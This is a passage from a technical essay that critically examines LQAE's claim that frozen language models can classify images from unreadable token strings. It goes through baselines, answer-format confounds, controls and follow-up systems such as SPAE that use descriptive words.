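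| System | 1 example per class | 3 examples | 5 examples | 1 example, shown twice | Average of 7 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQAE | 35.2 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 53.97 |
| Frozen | 33.7 | 66 | 66 | 63 | 51.3 |
| Untrained LQAE | 8.2 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 10.74 |
| ASCII art | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.59 |
| Picture features with linear classifier | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 11.71 |

With five classes, LQAE averaged 29.04% and Frozen 26.26%, while the untrained LQAE averaged 1.63%. Liu and colleagues conclude that LQAE beats a system trained on millions of image-text pairs, and that a large language model can pick up patterns in text that people cannot interpret.

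### What the scores mean against chance

Picking one of the two named labels at random would score 50%. LQAE's headline average is only four points higher, and all three baselines are far below 50%. Failing to recognise pictures doesn't fully explain a score of 10% on a two-way choice, so a system that scores this low must usually be writing something other than the two labels or consistently picking the wrong one.

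The evidence mostly points to invalid answers. The scoring accepts only the exact class name, so a paraphrase counts as wrong. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested Frozen without showing it the pictures. When the class names were invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", it scored 45% to 49%, about what guessing would give. With the real names, it scored 1.0% with one example per class, 12.6% with three and 33.0% with five. The model saw no pictures in either case, so the difference must come from how it produced the names.

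Showing the same two labelled strings a second time in the prompt similarly raised LQAE's score from 35.2% to 68.5%. The second copy adds no information about retrievers or buses, but it makes clearer what an answer should look like. Much of the gap between the one-example and five-example scores therefore also comes from how clearly the prompt shows the answer format.

The score of 69.8% with five different examples per class is the best evidence that the code is usable. In that setting, the instruction names both labels, the examples show the format, and the score is well above 50%. In the first section's terms, a predictor that is right 69.8% of the time on a balanced two-way choice removes about 0.12 bits of the one bit of uncertainty. This may be an underestimate, because some of the remaining errors could also be invalid answers. The 55-point gap between LQAE and its untrained version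 is much less informative because it combines two effects. The trained strings carry information about the picture, and they also lead the model to answer in the right form.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues argue that a blind version of the same system is a better baseline than random choice, because the model has to write its answer. That is a fair way to measure how much the pictures helped a given system. But if the blind version mostly gives invalid answers, a system can beat it by a wide margin and still do no better than random choice. Reporting the share of valid answers, and the accuracy among them, would separate the ability to give a valid answer from the ability to choose the right one. Liu and colleagues report only one combined score.

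The linear classifier's result is even stranger. A classifier fitted to two classes has to choose one of them, so it cannot give an invalid answer. If it scored 13.5%, reversing every answer would give 86.5%. The paper doesn't explain why this baseline did so much worse than chance, and until someone does, LQAE's advantage over it is weak evidence for LQAE. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues list ANIL, a conventional few-shot learner, at 84.2% with two classes and five examples of each, far above both Frozen and LQAE.

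The order of the examples could also affect the scores. According to the paper's appendix, each test takes one more picture from the first class than from the second, and the labelled pictures alternate, starting with the first class. If the extra picture is the one to classify, the right answer is always the label that came first. A model would then score 100% by always repeating the first label and 0% by always repeating the latest. In the paper's example prompt, the right answer is the second label, so Liu and colleagues may have varied the order in practice. The untrained LQAE's low scores also suggest that text-davinci-003 had no general preference for the first label. Still, shuffling the examples would have ruled out an effect of order.

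The paper gives neither error bars nor the number of test questions. With only 100 questions, 69.8% would still be about four standard errors above chance, so the basic result is probably not noise. The lead over Frozen is harder to establish. It is 3.8 points with five examples per class, which would reach two standard errors only with about 1,200 questions per system.

A further problem is that some of the five-way prompts would exceed OpenAI's limit for text-davinci-003, which was about 4,000 tokens, including the answer. Five examples of each of five classes, plus the new picture, come to 26 strings, or about 6,700 tokens. The best five-way score, 45.9%, came from a prompt that showed one example of each class six times, which would need about 7,900 tokens. The paper doesn't mention shortening the strings for these prompts. Among the five-way prompts that would fit whole, the highest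 score is 31.9%, from showing one example of each class twice, compared with 20% for random choice. All of the two-way prompts would fit.

### The effect of the language model's size

LQAE's lead over Frozen shrinks further once the language models are taken into account. The model behind LQAE's main results had 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as Frozen's, and Liu and colleagues attribute part of their advantage to this. They also tried their strings with two smaller OpenAI models, Curie and Babbage:

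| System | Language model's parameters | Two-way average (%) | Five-way average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQAE with Babbage | 1.3 billion | 23.85 | 14.70 |
| LQAE with Curie | 6.7 billion | 46.55 | 22.80 |
| Frozen | 7 billion | 51.3 | 26.26 |
| LQAE with Davinci | 175 billion | 53.97 | 29.04 |

With models of nearly equal size, Frozen scores 4.75 points higher with two classes and 3.46 points higher with five. Liu and colleagues call the Curie result competitive with Frozen, which seems reasonable because their encoder was trained without captions. But this comparison doesn't support the claim that LQAE produces better image inputs than training on captions does.

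Much of the improvement with model size in the table could come from larger models following the answer format more reliably, since Babbage's averages are below chance with both two and five classes. Larger models may also be better at finding patterns in unfamiliar codes. The smaller models accepted only about half as many tokens as text-davinci-003, and a two-way prompt with five examples per class needs about 2,800, which would be too many for them.

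### Shortened strings

To find out how much of the string the model needs, Liu and colleagues kept only the first part of each one:

| Tokens kept | Maximum size | Two-way average (%) | Five-way average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (25%) | 125 bytes | 15.45 | 1.45 |
| 128 (50%) | 250 bytes | 21.00 | 5.56 |
| 192 (75%) | 375 bytes | 50.56 | 20.85 |
| 256 (100%) | 500 bytes | 53.97 | 29.04 |

They suggest that the tokens may be partly redundant, because three quarters of them work nearly as well as the full string. That fits the two-way scores but not the five-way ones, where dropping the last quarter lowers the score by 28%.

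The results for shorter strings are hard to interpret. Even if half a string carried no information, a model that kept choosing between the two labels would score 50%, but the score was 21%. Shortening the strings must therefore have changed how the model answered as well as what it could tell about the picture. Because Liu and colleagues always kept the beginning of the string, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of their position. If the string follows the patches row by row, the first 64 tokens come from the top quarter of the picture, which is background in many photographs. The encoder can move information between patches, so these tokens may still reflect an object lower down, but the paper doesn't test how much they do. Keeping a random half of the tokens, with the gaps marked, would be a fairer test of redundancy.

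### Questions about pictures

Liu and colleagues also used Real-Fast-VQA, a visual question answering test that Tsimpoukelli and colleagues built. The prompt shows labelled pictures of two kinds of object, then asks a question about a new picture containing both. The questions are open-ended, such as what colour a car is, and an answer is correct only if it exactly matches the single listed answer.

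| System | 0 examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQAE | 0.0 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Frozen | 3.7 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Untrained LQAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper gives LQAE's average as 8.8%, but the four scores average 8.3%, compared with 8.0% for Frozen. When the prompt contains examples, LQAE has a small lead, but about seven in eight of its answers are still wrong.

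Part of this score may not depend on the pictures. A good language model can often guess a likely answer from the wording alone, because people ask predictable questions. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues measured this by training a version of Frozen on blacked-out pictures. On VQAv2, a larger set of questions, this blind version scored 33.3% with four examples, compared with 38.2% for the normal one. On Real-Fast-VQA, the blind version scored 3.7% with five examples.

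The untrained LQAE could have served as a similar control for Liu and colleagues, but it scored zero in every setting. A model with 175 billion parameters would very likely guess a common answer such as "white" at least once, so these prompts probably led it to write something that the scoring could not accept. A better control would be to ask text-davinci-003 the same questions with the strings of other pictures, which would keep the format identical.

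### A linear probe on the code

One experiment avoids the problem of answer format by using a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained to predict a label from a network's internal vectors. The probe can only output labels from a fixed list, so its answer is always valid. Liu and colleagues passed LQAE's tokens to RoBERTa and trained a probe on vectors from its intermediate layers to predict the picture's ImageNet class. The probe was right 35.6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

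The tokens therefore contain a lot of information about what is in the picture, far more than a reader would guess from the strings. Vectors from an ordinary VQ-VAE's encoder did much worse in the same test, even though Liu and colleagues gave both probes the same number of weights.

The probe and text-davinci-003 had similar accuracy on tasks of very different difficulty. The probe chose among 1,000 classes, while the language model scored 36.5% with five classes and five examples of each. But the probe learned from ImageNet's training labels, and the language model had at most 25 labelled strings. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the class information is present and fairly easy to extract after training, but not that a frozen model can find it from a few examples.

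The two measures also moved in opposite directions when Liu and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the weight of the language term in training, from 0.001 to 1. The probe's score rose from 35.6% to 36.9%, while the two-way average fell from 53.97% to 40.45%. A code can evidently hold slightly more class information for a trained probe and still be harder for a frozen model to use.

### Attempts to repeat the result

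No one appears to have published a replication of the classification result with a model from 2025 or 2026. The original setup is no longer available because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

Zhu, Wei and Lu (2024) came closest to replicating LQAE. In *Beyond Text*, they rebuilt it with LLaMA-2's vocabulary as a comparison for their own system, but used the rebuilt version only to repair damaged pictures. Their classification table repeats the scores from the original LQAE paper.

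In one of these tasks, the language model had to fill in a missing block at the centre of a picture's 16-by-16 grid of tokens. The prompt contained ten copies of the same picture's tokens, with 23% to 50% of the tokens in each copy replaced at random. A decoder then turned the completed grid into a picture. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, LQAE scored 18.01 on a standard measure of the difference between real and generated pictures, where lower is better. The new system scored 10.11, and a VQ-GAN, a later relative of the VQ-VAE, scored 14.08. LQAE came last on nearly every measure across the five repair tasks.

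This is poor evidence about whether a language model can tell what a picture shows. At any position, most of the ten copies still have the right token, so the model could do well by copying the most common token there. The result also depends on how well LQAE's decoder draws pictures, which doesn't affect classification.

*SPAE* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that picks words related to the picture, also tested a plainer 256-token code with a frozen language-model codebook. With five classes and one example of each, this code scored 19.5%, and an ordinary learned codebook scored 19.6%. Both scores are close to the 20% expected from random choice among five labels, so the language model, Google's PaLM 2, must have been answering with valid labels most of the time even when the code gave it almost no information. In the same setting, the original LQAE scored 15.7%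 and its untrained version 1.2%. The plainer code lacked LQAE's masking and RoBERTa stage, so its failure doesn't refute the original result.

Liu and colleagues have published their code, so repeating the two-way test with a current model should not be difficult. The repeat should shuffle the order of the labels, count invalid answers separately, and include prompts that replace the new picture's string with one from another class.

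## Whether the model reads the code or matches patterns

When text-davinci-003 labels a new picture string correctly, it may have identified the bus in the picture, or it may only have matched the string to similar ones labelled "school bus". The score is the same either way. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes few-shot prompting as pattern completion. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that some of the rule-following it reports requires patterns more abstract than which symbols occur together. These views are compatible. For picture strings, the useful question is what the model compares when it completes the pattern.

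### Three explanations and their predictions

Under token matching, the model picks the label whose example strings share the most tokens with the new string. Under embedding similarity, it compares tokens by their learned embeddings, so "cigar" counts as close to "tobacco". Under content recovery, it gets some information about what the picture shows from the string, much as it would from a caption.

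The simplest versions of token matching and embedding similarity score a new string $q$ against a labelled string $x$ like this:

$$S_{\text{token}} = \sum_i \max_j \,[q_i = x_j], \qquad S_{\text{embed}} = \sum_i \max_j \cos(e_{q_i}, e_{x_j})$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A real model would not compute exactly these sums, but they make the predictions easy to check on an invented example with six-token strings:

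| Picture | String |
|---|---|
| Example labelled "golden retriever" | tobacco Bristol pearl amend October crane |
| Example labelled "school bus" | sausage ankle elastic asphalt fish guitar |
| New picture A (a retriever) | October tobacco verdict pearl ankle poet |
| New picture B (a retriever) | cigar Birmingham diamond revise verdict poet |

Picture A shares three tokens with the retriever string and one with the bus string, so token matching, which only counts shared tokens, gives the right answer. Picture B shares no tokens with either example, so token matching can't choose between them. Embedding similarity still favours the retriever, because "cigar" is close to "tobacco", "Birmingham" to "Bristol", "diamond" to "pearl" and "revise" to "amend". No word in these strings suggests a dog, so neither method needs to recover any content.

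In strings of 256 tokens, a very small difference in overlap is enough to pick the right class more often than chance. Suppose each token of a new string has a 7% chance of also appearing in an example of its own class and a 6% chance of appearing in an example of the other class. If the tokens are independent, the expected overlaps are 17.9 and 15.4 tokens, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 5.6. Picking the class with the larger overlap would then be right about 68% of the time, close to LQAE's best two-way scores. A person comparing the strings would be unlikely to notice the difference. Liu and colleagues don't report how many tokens pictures of the same class share, so we don't know whether the real rates are close to these. Some of their strings are quite repetitive, though, and one passage contains the name "Jarrett" seven times.

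Now suppose someone replaces every word in the strings with a randomly chosen one, using the same one-to-one replacement throughout the prompt. "Tobacco" might become "window" in both the retriever example and picture A. The swap preserves which tokens are equal, so token matching still scores picture A 3 to 1. In picture B, "cigar" might become "Tuesday", which is unrelated to "window", so embedding similarity fails. The swap has this effect because the model has already learned embeddings for the words, whereas renumbering a code before training makes no difference.

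| Explanation | Words swapped consistently | Nonsense labels, with examples | Real labels, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | No change | No change | Chance |
| Embedding similarity | Falls to what exact repeats allow | No change | Chance |
| Content recovery | Falls, unless the model works out the swap | Little change | Above chance |

These predictions assume that the model always answers with one of the two labels and that the new words are about as common as the old ones. In the no-examples test, if a bus string contained "lorry", a model could choose "school bus" because the two are close in meaning. I would count this borderline case as a crude form of content recovery, since the string contains some information about the picture.

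Nonsense labels are a weak test because a model can attach them to content it has understood. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied this in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using readable sentences with labels such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept its label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by only about 8%. The models were therefore comparing sentences by class, not wording, even though the labels meant nothing.

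Exchanging real labels is more informative. Gao and Gao also labelled sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal". They compared these prompts with correctly labelled ones and found that the models' preference for an answer depended about equally on the examples and on the meaning of the label words. If the labels on picture strings were exchanged, a model that only matched the strings would follow the exchanged labels as readily as correct ones, whereas a model that recognised a bus would still tend towards "school bus".

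### The controls in the LQAE paper

Liu and colleagues used real class names throughout and report no classification test without examples. Their evidence on how the model uses the strings comes from changing how the strings are made:

| Version | Two-way average (%) | Five-way average (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LQAE | 53.97 | 29.04 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary VQ-VAE codes assigned to RoBERTa words | 3.24 | 0.00 | – |
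| Randomly initialised language model in training | 1.03 | 0.51 | 11.8 |
| Untrained LQAE | 10.74 | 1.63 | – |

"Language Quantized AutoEncoders" draws its main conclusion from the VQ-VAE version. An ordinary VQ-VAE also gives related patches related codes, and assigning an arbitrary word to each code preserves those relations. The paper argues that this version should have worked if text-davinci-003 only needed correlated symbols. Since it failed, the paper infers that LQAE's strings contain "non-arbitrary language structure" that the model can use.

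The failure is evidence against the idea that any consistent learned code is enough. But it doesn't rule out token matching, which depends on whether pictures of the same class share tokens. VQ-VAE tokens mostly record local colour and texture, so two photos of retrievers on different backgrounds may share no more tokens than a photo of a retriever and a photo of a bus. LQAE's encoder trains with half its tokens hidden, which could favour tokens that reflect the whole picture. So the two codes differ in what they record as well as in their words.

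The failure would also be expected if the model were matching similar embeddings. Because LQAE chooses words by their embeddings, a slightly different patch may get a different word with a similar embedding. When a VQ-VAE's codes are assigned to arbitrary words, neighbouring codes get unrelated words. The same problem would affect the version with a randomly initialised language model if its embedding table was also random, which the paper doesn't specify. That version's probe score was a third of LQAE's, so its strings may also have carried less usable information about the class.

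All of these versions score far below chance, so invalid answers may again explain much of the failure. Yu and colleagues' test of an ordinary learned codebook is easier to interpret because the score was almost exactly at chance. It supports the view that ordinary codes are of little use to a frozen model, at least with one example per class, but it doesn't show what makes LQAE's strings different.

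A cleaner control would keep the trained LQAE encoder and swap the words in its finished strings. The strings would then contain the same information about each picture, with the same repeats, and only the words would differ.

### Scores without task instructions

Without the instruction that names the two labels, LQAE scored 1.5% with two classes and 1% with five. These low scores are better evidence about the form of the answers than about whether the model recovers content from the code. Frozen, whose encoder was trained on captions, scored similarly, at 1.7% and 0.9%, and a model that recognised a retriever might write "dog", which the scoring would count as wrong.

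Gao and Gao's work suggests a possible reason. In the models they tested, certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) find the examples whose class matches the query and copy their labels. These heads are largely inactive until some label has appeared at least twice. When every label in the prompt was different, Qwen3-4B answered with a label 10% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 67% of the time.

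In LQAE's uninstructed setting, each label appears once. The instruction adds a second appearance and repeating the examples adds a third, and the two-way score rose sharply with each addition. This pattern fits the mechanism, but nobody has looked for the mechanism in text-davinci-003, a much larger model with further training on instructions. Liu and colleagues also tested the uninstructed prompt with only one example per class, so the score might have recovered with five.

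### Completing patterns in arbitrary symbols

The same text-davinci-003 can work with arbitrary symbols when the pattern is exact. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave it prompts in which each group of three digits is followed by its first two digits in reverse order. For example, "5 3 0" is followed by "3 5" and "7 6 1" by "6 7", so "4 8 5" should be followed by "8 4". They then replaced each digit with a random token from the vocabulary, using the same token for that digit throughout the prompt. Every 8 might become "falls" and every 6 might become "+#".

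One of their tests was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They wrote the grids out row by row as digits, and the model solved 85 of 800 puzzles. When they replaced the digits with random tokens, it solved an average of 44 across five different sets of tokens. The replacement also makes it less likely that the model was relying on memorised puzzles.

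Their other test generated new problems by combining simple operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating. Average accuracy was 75% with digits and 58% with random tokens. The gap depended on the length of the sequence and the number of operations:

| Tokens in the sequence | Operations | Digits (%) | Random tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 99 | 82 |
| 8 | 3 | 95 | 62 |
| 16 | 3 | 59 | 32 |
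| 32 | 0 (plain copying) | 100 | 83 |
| 32 | 3 | 32 | 13 |

Mirchandani and colleagues call this partial invariance to the choice of tokens. "Partial" matters here, since even plain copying got worse.

They also drew 100 random vectors with the same mean and spread as the existing embeddings, and fed them to an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google model, in place of learned embeddings. The model had to find which of three symbols differed from the other two. It did about as well as with ordinary tokens, but its accuracy fell when the vectors were spread twice as widely. For patterns this simple, a model can evidently compare symbols without having learned anything about them beforehand.

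### How both results can hold

Mirchandani and colleagues' puzzles and Liu and colleagues' VQ-VAE control both use arbitrary words. In the puzzles, a few symbols recur many times and an exact rule links input to output. The VQ-VAE control represents each picture as 256 tokens, and any link between those tokens and the picture's class is statistical, so a model can do well on the puzzles and still fail to find it.

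*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much irrelevant tokens reduce a model's accuracy. In one task, each example is a short sequence of random words followed by a label, which one of the words determines. With two possible label-determining words and two labels, Llama-3.1-8B was right 100% of the time with no irrelevant words, 90.7% with five and 71.8% with ten. If only one token in a picture string depended on the class, the model would have to find it among 255 others, so a usable string probably needs many tokens that differ between classes.

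The choice of words also matters. Niu and colleagues asked models to continue a random sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Models with at least 410 million parameters did this almost perfectly with common words but less well with rarer tokens. This may be another reason the VQ-VAE control failed, since an arbitrary assignment may use rarer words than LQAE does.

Tokenisation can also hide repeats. Mirchandani and colleagues found that ARC scores fell to near zero when the tokeniser merged neighbouring digits, because "86" is a different token from "8" followed by "6". LQAE's strings contain many fragments with no space between them, such as "Amberoothooth". When someone pastes such a string into a prompt, the new model's tokeniser may divide it differently, so the same fragment may become different tokens in two strings.

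*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the control missing from LQAE. It replaced some of the words in sentiment reviews and other test questions with unrelated words of similar frequency. In one version, each word always had the same replacement. In the other, the replacement was drawn again each time the word appeared, so there was no fixed substitution to learn. With 20 examples from a set of Amazon reviews, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.3% with consistent swaps and 64.7% with inconsistent ones. With 50 examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. Most other combinations of model and test showed smaller gains from consistent swaps, and two showed slight losses. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better overall, but the gap between its scores on consistent and inconsistent swaps was no larger.

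Fang and colleagues see this as evidence that models can learn to decipher the swapped text. But token matching could produce the same gap. If "love" always becomes "today", "today" appears mostly in positive reviews, and a model can use it as a sign of a positive review without working out that it stands for "love". Fang and colleagues also chose examples that contained the test question's swapped words, which makes this matching easier.

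They also looked inside the model and found that, as the prompt went on, it came to rate the replacement words as more likely than the originals. This could be a sign of deciphering, but it could also be because the replacements had appeared repeatedly in the prompt and the originals had not. The inconsistent version doesn't control for this repetition, because each of its replacements appeared less often.

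Matching can also be more sophisticated than counting repeats. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained models on algebra problems in which the symbols took on new meanings in every sequence. Besides copying answers, the models learned to recognise the identity element (the symbol that leaves others unchanged) and to reuse a result when the order of two symbols was reversed. This shows that a model can succeed with symbols that have no fixed meaning by inferring from the prompt how they relate. But these models were trained on the task, so a frozen model might not do the same with picture strings.

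### An experiment to separate the explanations

The test would use trained LQAE strings and a current model with open weights. Each prompt would have two classes and five examples of each, in shuffled order. Instead of letting the model write freely, the experimenter would compare the probabilities it gives the two labels, so every answer would be valid. The strings should contain only words that the model's tokeniser keeps whole. With 1,000 new pictures, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points. The experimenter would run the original prompts and four altered versions:

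1. Swap all the words in the strings consistently, using replacements of similar frequency. Token matching predicts almost no loss, while embedding similarity and content recovery predict a fall.
2. In the new string only, replace every token that also appears in an example with a close neighbour that does not. This removes exact repeats but keeps most of the similarity, so accuracy should fall to chance only under token matching.
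3. Remove the examples and keep the real class names. Only content recovery predicts that bus strings will make "school bus" more likely than retriever strings do. Comparing the two kinds of string cancels out any general preference for one label.
4. Exchange the labels in the examples. Matching of either kind predicts that the model will follow the exchanged labels as strongly as the original ones, while content recovery predicts a weaker preference.

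The model might use a mixture of methods, so the experimenter should also run a simple program that counts shared tokens and picks the label with the larger overlap. The most informative pictures are the ones this program mislabels. If the model makes the same mistakes, it is probably matching tokens. If it labels most of these pictures correctly, the altered prompts can show whether it relies on similar embeddings or on the picture's content.

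## Image codes restricted to words that describe the picture

LQAE's training had no term that favoured words related to the picture, so its strings don't show whether a usable image code has to be unreadable. Several teams have since added such a term or got the same effect another way. If a code becomes more readable without scoring lower, its unreadability was only a by-product of training, whereas a drop in scores means there is a trade-off between readability and performance.

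### The Semantic Pyramid AutoEncoder

Like LQAE, the Semantic Pyramid AutoEncoder (SPAE) of Yu and colleagues represents a picture as tokens from a language model's vocabulary and keeps their embeddings fixed. One version uses about 65,000 tokens from PaLM 2, and another uses the 99,000 tokens of an OpenAI vocabulary.

The encoder turns a picture of 128 by 128 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of vectors. SPAE then describes the grid in six layers of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256 tokens. The first layer has a word for one position near the centre, the second has words for four positions spread over the grid, and the last two cover every position. The full code has 597 tokens, but a user can stop after any layer and keep, for example, only the 5 tokens of the first two layers or the 21 of the first three.

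By the paper's formula, every position ends up with two or three words, and the decoder receives the average of their embeddings. Each new word corrects the error left by the earlier ones:

$$z_l = z + \sum_{i<l} (z - e(k_i))$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's vector at a position, $e(k_i)$ is the embedding of the word already chosen there in layer $i$, and $z_l$ is the target of the next lookup. Take $z$ = (0.6, 0.5) and the four-entry codebook from the first section. The nearest entry is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 0.41. The next target is (0.6, 0.5) + (−0.4, 0.5) = (0.2, 1.0), so the lookup picks (0, 1). The average of the two entries is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.01 from $z$.

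A more common method, residual quantisation, looks up the leftover (−0.4, 0.5) itself and adds the result to the first entry. That also picks (0, 1), but the sum is (1, 1), which is as far from $z$ as the first entry was. A learned codebook can get round this by including short vectors for small corrections, whereas word embeddings have fixed lengths. With two layers of 256 tokens, averaging gave an FID of 5.08 and residual quantisation 6.05. (FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, is the picture-difference measure from the earlier sections; lower is better.)

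The push towards descriptive words comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, and a picture's vector is similar to that of a phrase that fits it. For each training picture, Yu and colleagues scored every vocabulary item with CLIP and rescaled the scores so that the best was 1 and the worst 0. A word needs at least 0.98 to be a candidate for the first layer, and 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 for the next four. The extra loss for a randomly drawn candidate $c$ is

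$$-\log \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_l - e(c) \rVert^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert z_l - e(k) \rVert^2)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It falls when the encoder's vector moves closer to the candidate's embedding than to those of other words. The sixth layer has no such term. The rest of the loss rewards decoded pictures that look like the originals.

### Five words against 256 tokens

Yu and colleagues ran LQAE's classification test with the same language model, text-davinci-003, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. With five SPAE tokens, the model averaged 69.51% accuracy on two classes and 53.91% on five. With LQAE's unreadable 256-token strings, it had averaged 53.97% and 29.04%. Some of LQAE's five-class prompts were probably too long for the model, which would exaggerate the gap. But with one example per class, where both prompts would fit, SPAE scored 63.0% and LQAE 15.7%.

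However, when the prompt did not name the labels, the five-token code scored only 5.3% with two classes, almost as low as LQAE. Words related to the picture did not get text-davinci-003 to answer in the right form either.

The comparison has a serious confound. CLIP learned which words go with which pictures from image-text pairs, and the extra loss passes some of that information to SPAE's encoder. LQAE's training used no such pairs. SPAE's words may work better because the language model has learned their meanings, or because the CLIP loss trained the encoder to capture the features of a picture that matter. The consistent word swap described in the previous section could distinguish these explanations because it would remove only the words' meanings and keep everything CLIP contributed. Yu and colleagues don't report such a test.

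Most of SPAE's ability carried over to kinds of object it had not been trained on. Leaving the 20 test classes out of its training pictures lowered the five-token code's average two-way accuracy with PaLM 2 from 77.74% to 72.93%.

Their other comparisons hold more things constant. The first three rows below show single-layer codes of the same length. The accuracy figures are for PaLM 2 with five classes and one example of each.

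| Code | Tokens | FID | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned codebook | 256 | 5.48 | 19.6 |
| Frozen vocabulary | 256 | 7.44 | 19.5 |
| Frozen vocabulary with CLIP loss | 256 | 5.17 | 46.2 |
| SPAE, first two layers | 5 | – | 64.2 |
| SPAE, first three layers | 21 | – | 65.1 |
| SPAE, first five layers | 341 | 9.49 | 46.3 |
| SPAE, all six layers | 597 | 4.41 | 35.7 |

Replacing the learned codebook with a fixed vocabulary made the decoded pictures worse. Adding the CLIP loss made them better than those from the learned codebook and raised accuracy from chance to 46.2%. In this comparison, pushing the code towards descriptive words did not make the pictures worse, but the CLIP loss also added outside knowledge that the other two codes lacked.

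Yu and colleagues acknowledge that codes built from a frozen vocabulary need more tokens for the same picture quality. SPAE names pictures best with 21 words, but its first 341 tokens give a worse reconstruction than 256 tokens from a learned codebook. Long codes are also awkward in prompts. With all 597 tokens per picture, two-way accuracy fell from 73.8% with one example per class to 62.4% with five, even though extra examples should help. The five-example prompt contains about 6,600 tokens of picture code.

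Choosing words that describe a picture also conflicted somewhat with reconstructing it. SPAE's training includes a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a trained vision network computes from the decoded and original pictures. Without this loss, the accuracy of the 21-token code rose from 65.1% to 69.5%, but the full code's reconstructions became much worse, with FID rising from 4.41 to 40.47.

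### How much of SPAE's code a person could read

For a photograph of an espresso machine, the upper layers contain "presso", "blender", "stove" and "pouring", along with the Dutch "koffie" and the Danish "kaffe". A person could probably guess the subject from these words. The words come from many languages, and Yu and colleagues print machine translations beside some of them.

The fifth layer accepts words that fit the picture much more loosely, and the sixth has no guidance towards meaning at all. The sixth layer's 256 tokens refine the picture's appearance, so there is no reason to expect a person to understand them. Together these two layers hold 512 of the 597 tokens, or 86%. SPAE's full code is therefore a short list of keywords followed by a much longer, mostly unreadable stretch.

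A language model may still use the layers that people cannot read. In Yu and colleagues' examples, PaLM 2 made up captions when it had only five words. It began to write reasonable captions at 85 words, and complex scenes could need all 597. Someone who checked only the readable layers could miss information that the model used to write its caption.

Yu and colleagues did not test the codes on people. They used CLIP's similarity score to measure how well the words fit the picture, and it averaged 0.188 for the first layer, 0.158 for the full code and 0.146 for a frozen vocabulary without guidance. But CLIP also supplied the training signal, so these scores mainly confirm that the training worked. An easy and much better test would be to show people the first 21 words and ask them to pick the right picture from several.

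### Two other ways to get descriptive words

SPAE trains its encoder and decoder together, so ordinary words can take on meanings that only those two networks share. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, avoided this by using a text-to-image generator as the decoder, trained beforehand on captioned pictures and then frozen. The encoder has to write 75 tokens from which this generator can redraw the picture, so it does best with words in their usual sense. They call the result a "scrambled caption". For a photograph of a dog asleep in a street, it includes "white creamy labrador retriever lying lying".

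Given these strings, PaLM 2 classified images correctly 97.0% of the time when there were five classes and one example of each. Captions helped here too, and more directly than in SPAE, because the encoder was built on a vision network trained with image-text pairs. When Wei and colleagues trained that network from scratch instead, accuracy was 72.2%, though the decoder's knowledge still came from captions.

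They also describe the strings of SPAE and LQAE as a "cipher code" that only the decoder trained with them can interpret. This is an overstatement for SPAE, because frozen language models classified pictures from its words without its decoder.

Zhu and colleagues' Vision-to-Language tokenizer uses separate codes for understanding a picture and for redrawing it. For understanding, a picture gets 5 or 21 "global" tokens, which are the closest matches according to CLIP from a list of 11,908 words and word combinations such as "flavoredcoffee". For redrawing, it gets 256 "local" tokens from LLaMA-2's vocabulary, with no term that favours descriptive words.

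With five global tokens, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 averaged 81.5% with five classes, well above SPAE's best average of 61.86% with the larger PaLM 2. Choosing the global tokens requires only a frozen CLIP and a fixed list, with no training for reconstruction. Much of SPAE's success at classification could therefore also come from CLIP's ability to name what is in a picture.

### Unreadable by default or for a reason

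A code can be unreadable because training did not reward readability, as with the arbitrary numbering of a VQ-VAE's codebook, or because readable text would hold less information in the same space.

English is predictable, which limits how much information each word can carry. Chan and colleagues' grammar had a perplexity of 25 on English captions, or $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ bits per word. An arbitrary RoBERTa token can carry up to 15.6 bits. At these rates, a fluent caption would need about 860 words to hold as much information as LQAE's 256 tokens can.

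The effect of restricting the code to descriptive words depends on the task. Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, which one or two well-chosen words can supply, whereas redrawing a picture takes thousands. The restriction should therefore do little harm when the code only has to name objects, and much more when it has to preserve detail. Lists of keywords are a compromise between full sentences and unreadable codes, because they leave out the predictable parts of a sentence but people can still understand them.

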